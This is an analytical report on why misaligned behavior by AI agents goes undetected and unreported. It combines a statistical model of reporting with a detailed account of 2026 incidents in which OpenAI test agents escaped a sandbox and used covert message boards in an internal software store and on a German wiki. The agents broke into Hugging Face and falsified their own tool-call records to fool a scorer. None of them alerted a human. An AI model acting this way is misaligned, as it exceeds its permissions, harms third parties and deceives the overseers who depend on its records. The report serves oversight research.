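# Blind spots in detecting and reporting misaligned behavior of deployed AI agents

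## What a record without catastrophes can show

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a set of accounts, to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent repairing a program may open dozens of files, install software, look up an error message online and rewrite the code, often without a person approving each step. The user learns what the agent did mostly from what it leaves behind, and the public learns only what somebody decides to publish.

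Some agent behavior is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly goes against what the developer or user intended or permitted. Here "knowingly" means that the agent crossed a limit stated in its instructions or its own written reasoning, so an ordinary bug does not count. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) use mental terms in a similarly limited way in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of recent AI incidents. When they write that an agent "believed" or "sought" something, they are reporting the content of its reasoning text and make no claim about a mind.

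That reasoning text is the chain of thought, which a model writes before it acts or answers. Together with the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, it makes up the transcript, the stored record of one run. Today's agents reason in language that people can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, calls this somewhat fortuitous, because training for efficiency could push models toward notations that nobody can follow. A monitor is a person, rule or AI model that reads agent activity and flags what looks wrong. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems, though it can fail to do so. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running with reduced guardrails because OpenAI believed they were in a sandbox, according to Associated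 Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

Where an agent was running also matters. In a training run, the developer is still shaping the model by rewarding some of its behavior. In an evaluation, the developer or an outside tester gives the model tasks to find out what it can or will do, sometimes with the usual safeguards off. The other two settings are internal use, by the developer's own staff, and use by customers. An incident in an evaluation can prove that a model is capable of an act, but it doesn't show how often customers' agents do it, because those agents work on other tasks, with other safeguards, and with different people (or no people) watching.

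### The clean-record argument

Several writers hold that AI's record so far counts against binding legal limits on it. Arkoudas makes this argument most directly in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, apparently written in 2024. He argues that a decision to regulate must rest on a technology's actual impact on a specific problem, compared with a baseline, and not on fears about how someone might later misuse the technology. By that test, he argues, AI is a poor candidate for special law because ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI. He also describes past alarms that came to nothing, such as a German newspaper's warning in 1819 that street lighting would give people colds and make robbers bold. He accepts strict rules for the software in reactors and aircraft but objects to laws that treat AI as a separate class.

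Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, gives a reason to doubt that AI's harms are merely late. Leaving medicine aside, he writes, the risks of groundbreaking technologies "usually manifest themselves quickly." He points out that people died as soon as cars, railroads and airplanes came into use. He likens the worrying incidents of 2026 to crash tests in which the testers first removed the cars' seatbelts, airbags and automatic braking.

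Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay published after the Hugging Face intrusion, gives the boldest version of the factual premise. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and it attributes every high-profile incident to models in training, in settings their developers had built to test the models' limits. There may also be time to correct failures that do occur in use. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment, or making models act as people intend, is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him but disagrees.

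Together, these points make a serious argument. If a technology is dangerous, its dangers appear early. Commercial AI models have been widely used for years, with safeguards on, and no catastrophe has followed. The frightening cases come from tests. Developers can correct small failures as they appear, whereas binding limits impose immediate costs for an uncertain benefit, so lawmakers should wait until a harm is demonstrated and then regulate that harm. None of these writers makes the whole argument, and the Breakthrough Journal essay does call on governments to account for real risks, chiefly people misusing AI.

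A related argument starts from failed predictions. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. His evidence was that several companies' models had stayed close in performance, where others had predicted that one would race ahead, though he added that this could change. One of Gyges's arguments against a ban or moratorium, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, is that human values turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model. These claims are about what kind of technology arrived, so unlike the clean-record argument, they don't need an incident record to support them.

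Breakthrough Journal states the argument's factual premise a little too strongly. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. According to the Associated Press, its assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, which does not look like a test of limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also mentions two well-known failures in users' hands. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database, and another agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched. Neither was a catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that either agent knowingly broke a limit. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that the public record contains no catastrophe caused by a customer's misaligned agent. The strength of that evidence depends on what the record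 would contain if agents had been misbehaving.

### Five steps from an act to the public

Before the public can hear of misaligned behavior, some system must record it. That step fails if nobody logs the run or somebody deletes the log too soon. A monitor must then read the record and recognize the behavior as misaligned. This is hardest with covert action, which the agent hides or disguises as ordinary work. Next, the monitor must escalate the behavior to someone with the authority to stop the agent or open an inquiry. Finally, somebody must disclose it to the people affected or to the public.

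What a monitor reads and what it recognizes together determine its recall, the share of real cases that it finds. Recall is difficult to estimate because a search's results don't include the cases it missed.

Cases that users encounter can go unreported at several of these points. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered suspected cases of AI scheming from posts on X, notes that many people who encounter odd behavior never report it. Less technical users may not recognize it as noteworthy, and professional developers may be unable to share a transcript because of confidentiality. Companies that find a failure have no obvious place to report it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the general incident databases capture harms only once they are public, and that no aggregator exists for the subtler failures organisations regularly discover in their own deployments.

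The reporting probability, d, is the chance that a given act ends up in the public record. It is the product of the five chances if each is the chance that an act passes a step, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The numbers in this table are invented, only to show how fast the product shrinks.

| Step | Invented chance | Left of 1,000 acts |
|---|---|---|
| A system records the act | 0.6 | 600 |
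| A monitor reads the record | 0.2 | 120 |
| The monitor recognizes misbehavior | 0.5 | 60 |
| The monitor escalates it | 0.5 | 30 |
| Somebody discloses it | 0.3 | 9 |

Multiplying the steps in the table gives d = 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.009. No single step looks scandalous, but together they mean that an organisation could read a fifth of its logs and recognise half of the misaligned acts in them, and the public would still learn of only nine acts in a thousand.

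### How much silence rules out

Let p be the misbehavior rate, the chance that one run contains an act of misaligned behavior, and let n be the number of runs. The chance that a given run produces a public report is then pd, and the chance that it produces none is 1 − pd. If the runs are independent, the chance of hearing nothing from all n of them is

(1 − pd)ⁿ ≈ exp(−npd),

where the approximation is good as long as pd is small.

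Now suppose that nobody has reported anything. A high p would make that silence surprising, and the usual convention rejects any value of p under which the silence had less than a 5 percent chance. Setting exp(−npd) equal to 0.05 gives npd = 2.996, or about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the misbehavior rate is therefore

p ≤ 3/(nd).

With d = 1, this is the "rule of three" from medical statistics. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. After n patients without one, where n is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can therefore rule out a complication rate above 3 percent, but not a lower one. The rule assumes that the surgeon would have noticed any complication, and dividing by d removes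 that assumption.

With 10 million runs, another invented number, and the d of 0.009 from the table, the bound is 3/(10,000,000 × 0.009), or about 0.000033 acts per run. Having no recorded acts is thus compatible with up to about 330 acts across all the runs. A reader who assumed that every act gets recorded (d = 1) would put the limit at 3, about a hundred times lower.

If d were exactly 1, the absence of public reports would mean that no act had occurred, and the 3 would be the most that another 10 million runs could be expected to bring. At d = 0.009, the bound also applies to the past: if agents had committed 330 acts, each with a 0.9 percent chance of becoming public, there would be a 5 percent chance that none did. The 330 is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the absence of public reports is also consistent with zero acts.

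It is also better to estimate d by multiplying central estimates for the five steps, with an honest range around the product, than by multiplying a pessimistic lower bound for each step. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when such bounds are combined. If each step's chance has a 5 percent probability of lying below its bound, and the five are independent, the probability that all five lie below their bounds is about three in ten million.

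### Silence and prior belief

The bound shows which rates the record excludes. We can also use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far the record should change someone's existing opinion.

Suppose that agents commit 100 acts of misaligned behavior in a year. If each act has a 0.009 chance of being publicly reported (d = 0.009), the expected number of reports is 0.9, and the chance of a year with no reports is exp(−0.9), or 0.41. At d = 0.5, the expected number is 50, and the chance of no reports is about 2 in 10²², so a year with no reports would refute the assumption of 100 acts.

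Someone who starts at even odds between "100 acts a year" and "none" should, after a silent year at d = 0.009, lower the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.41/(1 + 0.41), which is 0.29. That is a modest shift. At d = 0.5, a silent year would lower the probability almost to zero.

The answer depends on the starting odds, however it is calculated. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on possible events that have not yet appeared in the data, argues for being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means putting all the available information into the prior and then working with the whole range of posterior probabilities. A deliberately cautious bound may backfire when used in a later decision. For AI agents, the available information includes laboratory experiments and incidents from training and evaluation. Readers who take this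 evidence as a sample of what models tend to do will start with a high probability of hidden misbehavior, while those who accept Hanania's crash-test comparison will start with a low one.

When d is low, the record barely changes either reader's view. Critics of the clean-record argument can easily forget that gaps in the record, though they weaken the evidence for safety, are not evidence of danger.

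### Where the formula is weak

Both calculations assume that acts are independent and that every act has the same d. Neither assumption is realistic, and the most likely departures from them make a clean record even less informative.

If the 100 acts all come from one flaw in one model, and a monitor catches either the whole pattern or none of it, the public learns of all the acts or none of them. The acts then provide only one chance of detection, so at d = 0.009 the chance that none becomes public is 0.991 instead of 0.41.

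Or suppose that nobody knows how good the monitoring was, and d is equally likely to have been 0.5 or 0.009. The chance that 100 acts would all go undetected is the average of the chances at those two values, which is 0.20. Plugging the average d, about 0.25, into the formula instead gives a chance of less than one in a hundred billion. Using a single average d therefore overstates how much a clean record shows, often enormously.

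The value of d also varies between acts. It is high for conspicuous, clumsy acts and low for covert ones, which are meant to escape notice. The acts that become public are therefore a biased sample, and *Scheming in the wild* expects its own collection to lean toward behavior dramatic enough for someone to post about it.

The record also has a disclosure lag, which is the time from an event, or from its discovery, until those affected or the public hear of it. Anthropic disclosed the July 18 police tip on October 9, 83 days later. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities, and Google made this public on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anyone who checked the record in August would have found neither incident. So for the most recent months, d is always lower than it will eventually be.

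### Does a catastrophe reveal itself?

A defender of the clean record can accept all of this and still rely on the record, because the argument was about catastrophes. People would notice a long blackout or a mass poisoning even without a developer's log. Hospitals, insurers and journalists keep their own records and have strong reasons to read, escalate and publish them. For such events d is close to 1, so the rule of three applies without the correction.

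This seems right, although people would see the harm but might miss an agent's part in it. The research lab Transluce found attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June 2026. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity that it had attributed to the company's agents. But investigators would look much harder after a disaster than after a failed hacking attempt, and it would be strange if they missed the cause every time. The lack of any known case is good evidence that no misaligned agent has yet caused a catastrophe.

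But people who want binding limits mostly worry about what later models will do. The relevant part of today's record is the precursors, in which an agent works around a permission, conceals a failed test or uses a password it was never given, but does little or no damage. These events have a low d because nobody outside is hurt enough to notice, and the transcript may be the only trace.

Hanania's historical examples, early cars and airplanes, did reveal their risks quickly, through many small accidents that each left a wreck in public view. His rule of thumb therefore applies to technologies whose precursors have a high d. Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism depends even more on a high d. A developer can learn from its failures only if it finds them, and other developers and regulators can learn only from those that somebody reports. Optimism based on trial and error therefore needs a better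 record of failures than pessimism does.

The other difficulty is that n counts runs of past models. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some stage the series will pass human intelligence. If a model lacks the skill to break out of a sandbox, ten million runs without a breakout reflect that lack and are almost no evidence about a successor that has the skill. Garriga-Alonso would answer that progress has been extremely smooth, so each model resembles the last and some of the old record carries over. Some of it probably does, but how much is a large part of the two camps' disagreement, and the formula has no term for it.

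Arkoudas's demand that law respond to actual impact presupposes that somebody is measuring that impact. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. They cite the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence helped delay action. They conclude that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks, which is a narrower proposal than limiting AI itself. Someone who shares Arkoudas's distaste for speculative law could accept that, but would want to know what the reporting costs and who pays for it.

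The disclosures of 2026 shifted the public argument from whether the record was clean to the harder question of how complete it is. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had reached or broken into outside systems, nearly always in training or evaluation. In several cases, someone other than the developer made the incident public first. Collections of such cases still don't show how often they occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which indexes public reports of agent failures, found across 336 records that the type of disclosure accounts for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how autonomously the agents acted. Lemieux and Abouzeid decline to estimate how often the behavior they study occurs, because their sample contains only disclosed cases. Even readers who find the incidents reassuring now have a reason to ask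 for more disclosure. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes the incidents to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate, but it still urges the US Congress to require companies to disclose safety incidents confidentially.

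## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings seen but not acted on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in on July 20, a week after it ended, but its staff had already seen some of the behavior behind it in May, June and early July. All of this happened in training runs and evaluations on OpenAI's own research systems, so the case is weak evidence about how often customers' agents misbehave. It is much better evidence about how a company can fail to act on warnings.

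OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, gives the fullest account of who saw what. Companies have reasons to leave things out when they describe their own staff's actions, but most of what OpenAI concedes is embarrassing, which is some reason to believe those parts.

### Notes in the software store

OpenAI's research agents often had no direct internet access. They installed software from an internal store called Artifactory, and many of them shared one login for it. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file there.

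On May 12, an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, more agents found notes like this one and added their own, and over time Artifactory became a message board. The shared login let agents write files, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this. Also on May 13, an agent looking for the same protein file used a Hugging Face user's access token that somebody had already exposed online.

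The May 12 note was recorded, and investigators could later date it to the minute, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing it at the time.

By May 26, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online when their runs did not allow it. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told. It does say that in early July, almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Most likely, the team's observation never reached them.

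### The June alert and the July repair

The next warning came from ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the most its models could do. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents seem to have looked for help mainly when they were making no progress through honest work.

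On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search across a network for open entry points. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

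It's hard to say which of the five steps failed here. A system had recorded the activity, a monitor had read it, and people had correctly identified both the agents and the board. They may have recognized the behavior without recognizing its importance, because a port sweep can easily look like part of an evaluation of hacking skill. They also seem not to have known that agents had held administrator access since the previous day, because OpenAI reports finding the evidence for it only on July 5. Escalation was also incomplete, because the leaders still didn't know about the board a week later. The five-step scheme itself is incomplete as well, because it assumes that people who receive a warning and can act on it will do so.

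The agents carried on for another week, until the volume of their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. An alert followed on July 5. This time responders found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorized user account. They took the installation offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which develops Artifactory, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

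OpenAI responded quickly and competently, but its account describes only the repair of a software flaw. Nothing in it suggests that anybody asked why agents in separate runs were writing to each other. OpenAI's disclosure to JFrog also covered the flaw but, as far as the account shows, not the agents that had found it. The company later acknowledged that agent behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

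The repair also left the cause in place. A fresh installation wiped the messages from the old board, but the main model in the July evaluations had been trained while the board existed. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels like the board. On July 8, agents running that model built a new board by a different method.

### The break-in, and how OpenAI found it

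Agents reached a public website from the rebuilt system at 00:06 UTC on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. They ran their own commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's systems were recording the agents, but no monitor flagged them, and OpenAI's timeline contains no alert from those days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13.

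Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

A different attack triggered the alert that finally led to action, at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Agents in the research environment were taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the monitoring tool detected unusual activity around login permissions. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

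On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its systems and had found an OpenAI server name while investigating. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

Once OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, the last two steps took about a day. But if the discovery is dated to the internal team's sighting in May, disclosure took eight weeks. Whether any law required a report depends on how California and the European Union define a reportable incident.

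### Did anybody notice?

Press accounts of these months seem to contradict each other. The Indian Express reported that agents hacked through multiple systems for two months "without anyone realizing what the agents were doing". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, citing the sighting in May and the alert of June 27. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, makes the narrower claim that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

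Forlini and Axios are both right, because they describe different things. Until July 20, nobody at OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. But people at OpenAI did know about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of Artifactory, each at a different time and apparently without connecting them. The Indian Express's wording is fair if it means that nobody understood the whole pattern, but too strong if "anyone" includes the team in May or the responders in June.

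OpenAI's staff and tools produced three warnings before the intrusion. The failures came after those warnings, when people had to decide what they meant and who needed to hear about them. More monitors are therefore only part of the remedy. Monitoring was missing during the intrusion, and more monitors might have caught the intrusion, but they would not by themselves have changed the decision of June 27.

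The three warnings are also examples of the precursors discussed earlier. The May and June sightings made news in late August, and only because a much more conspicuous event had forced an investigation. If the agents had stopped before reaching Hugging Face, the public would probably never have heard about the sightings.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly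 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in an unintended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

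The agents also knew that they were outside their task. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents raised ethical doubts, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what agents did. METR searched its transcripts for any agent that tried to alert a human and found none, though between three and six had considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Developers therefore can't count on agents to report each other, even when hundreds of them can see that something is wrong.

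OpenAI set narrow terms for this investigation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, points to the limits on access and staffing. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't query the main model or search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material they saw dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the message boards of May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the attack was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

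OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also says that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

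OpenAI also deserves some credit for extending the review beyond the planned two days, because the report would have been noticeably worse otherwise. The original plan covered about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's researchers, told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

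The most important limit for the detection timeline, though, is that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. There is good outside evidence about what the agents did in the week of the attack, but almost none about what OpenAI's staff knew. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine whether staff properly escalate and review monitors' flags. Such an examination could have tested OpenAI's account of May 26 and June 27.

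### Tool records that were false

Fear of the scorer also led dozens of agents to work on ways to falsify the record of their own tool calls. By July 11 they could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent of its set. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed some falsifications that it knew about from other evidence.

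OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but it says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR, however, says that the false outputs appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, and neither organization says that they do. METR has stronger evidence on whether the transcripts contained false entries, because it gives a count and describes particular cases.

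The damage was limited here. An agent had to set up the deception with steps that were visible in the transcript, and METR found no successful attempt to rewrite earlier entries. The agents were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. But this kind of falsification undermines the first of the five steps, which looks like the safest, because a company can store every transcript and still have an incorrect record of what its agents did.

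The agents discussed the falsification openly in their chains of thought, apparently assuming that no scorer would look there. The chains of thought were therefore the most honest part of the record, but OpenAI was not monitoring them in these runs.

### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI already used AI models to read other models' chains of thought and flag signs of misbehavior. This monitoring mainly covered its employees' use of coding agents, and research runs such as the ExploitGym evaluations were largely outside it. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

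That is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it made the comparison, and it says that hindsight improved the recall of its reviews of past runs. It also doesn't say how many harmless runs the same system would have flagged. As a hypothetical example, a monitor that wrongly flags one run in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million runs, and ten real cases would be easy to miss among them. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the European policy think tank cep, makes a similar objection. It argues that concealment was not the main problem, since some agents openly acknowledged in their reasoning that their actions were illegitimate. The difficulty is finding such passages among millions of runs. The first signs that OpenAI's staff could act on came from infrastructure monitoring instead.

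Another reason for doubt is that the outside researchers had to leave most of the transcript reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

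In one example from METR, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

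Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes such failures as a sign that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a very effective defense. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, who found that the AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details. This seems right as a warning but a bit too strong as a conclusion. Reconstructing a plot among 1,200 agents is much harder than noticing that one agent is using a stolen password, and a monitor only needs to do the latter. But a monitor that accepts an agent's excuses will still miss cases at the recognition step, where a plausible excuse does the most harm.

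OpenAI also changed what happens after a flag, and this may matter more than the monitor does. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and the most severe alerts now page people at any hour. If those people can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27 the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would have had to show that the alert was false for the run to continue. How well the rule works will depend on the number of false alarms, because staff who have dismissed many of them will find it easy to dismiss a real alert.

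### OpenAI's defense, and what it means for customers

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were running "under reduced safeguards". In its technical report, the company argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. The first of its three reasons is that its classifiers would have flagged the dangerous ExploitGym work. METR did not test this, but thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

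The second reason is an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident, which measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared its usual research setup with a production setup, which adds the product's system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The rate of such attacks was more than 100 times lower with the production setup. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" drop this far. It describes the production setup as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it's unclear whether OpenAI ran one comparison or two.

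The third is auto-review, a Codex mode in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. The reviewer can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI applied auto-review to some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

These points are a good reason not to treat the incident as typical of ordinary use. It involved an unreleased research model running with its filters off on a hacking task that may be impossible, which is very different from a customer asking Codex to fix a website. Neither report shows a customer's agent doing anything comparable.

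The experiment doesn't show that customers' agents are safe, though, because OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rate for the hundredfold reduction. If agents in the research setup attacked outside systems in 10 percent of runs, the production setup would bring that down to 1 in 1,000, which is still 10,000 attacks in 10 million runs. If the starting rate were 0.01 percent, the same number of runs would contain about 10 attacks. Both starting rates are invented, and both calculations assume ExploitGym tasks, which few customers set. The true number for customers could be far lower than either, but we can't determine it from this experiment.

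The protections also vary among customers. OpenAI recommends auto-review, which suggests that some customers go without it, and companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models write their own system prompts. Auto-review covers only actions that need elevated permissions. The first message board began as notes that agents wrote with a login they were allowed to use, so a reviewer like this might not have flagged them.

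Most importantly, all three safeguards lower p, the misbehavior rate, but do little to raise d, the chance that an act becomes public. When auto-review blocks an action, the user may see a warning and the developer may keep a log entry, but no outside company has to clean up its servers and publish an explanation. The July incident became public because the victim could detect an intrusion and was willing to disclose it. When a customer's agent misbehaves inside the customer's own systems, there may be no one who is able to detect it and willing to disclose it, and OpenAI's experiments don't measure how often anyone would find out.

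## Agent activity that outsiders found first

Hugging Face was able to detect the intrusion into its own systems, but many websites have no security staff. DseWiki, a quiet wiki for German-speaking software developers, had a moderator who deleted spam. OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board in May and June 2026. The public learned of this on September 4 from four independent researchers, not from OpenAI.

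The agents were running in an evaluation, not working for customers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that each agent got a question that required a number from a public statistics website, then variations of the same question after waits, for five or six questions in all. An agent on its fourth question could therefore help one still on its second. The agents' messages fit a research test much better than a test of hacking ability, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes as the likely setting. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the four researchers think the agents had permission to read the internet but not to write on it.

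### Six weeks on a quiet wiki

In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives a timeline based on the researchers' report. Agents posted test links on a different wiki on May 11 and began leaving lists of links on DseWiki on May 24. The moderator noticed them on June 2 and started deleting pages. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. On June 19, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. The edits stopped on June 22, apart from some final edits on July 1 and 2. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but the test may have ended.

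It isn't clear that the cheating helped. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026), a reconstruction from public records, found no robust link between how much the agents coordinated and how far they progressed. The records don't show whether the agents' answers were correct.

The moderator saw the edits within nine days and, according to Business Today (2026), spent time every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. The moderator took the pages for spam, even though many of the usernames contained "OpenAI". This was a sensible guess, since the pages were lists of links on an old wiki. In terms of the five steps, the wiki recorded the activity and a person read it, but the recognition step failed. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the activity as "undetected until late August", which is true only in the sense that nobody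 outside OpenAI had publicly identified it.

### How the researchers found and counted the edits

After the Hugging Face attack, the four researchers went looking for other agents on the internet. They guessed that agents with permission only to read might still be writing to some old websites, which save a change when a visitor opens a specially written web address. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software work this way, and its answer included early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was UseModWiki, the software family that DseWiki belongs to. They found the agents' edits in late August.

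By then the moderator had deleted almost everything, typically about fifteen days after an agent created the page. The researchers recovered the deleted pages from server logs with the wiki operator's help and published the whole edit history, which contains 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages under 3,103 usernames. De Marzo and colleagues excluded three accounts that belonged to people, which left 13,661 edits. Press accounts give higher totals, perhaps because they include other wikis. Ars Technica reports the highest, 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

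One agent could use several usernames, so Lütje instead estimated the number of test runs from the random calendar date that the test environment gave each run. More runs tend to produce more distinct dates, just as a larger crowd tends to have more distinct birthdays. The central estimate is 876 runs, and alternative methods give between about 800 and 1,400. If that is right, the reports of "thousands of agents" are too high, probably by a factor of two or more.

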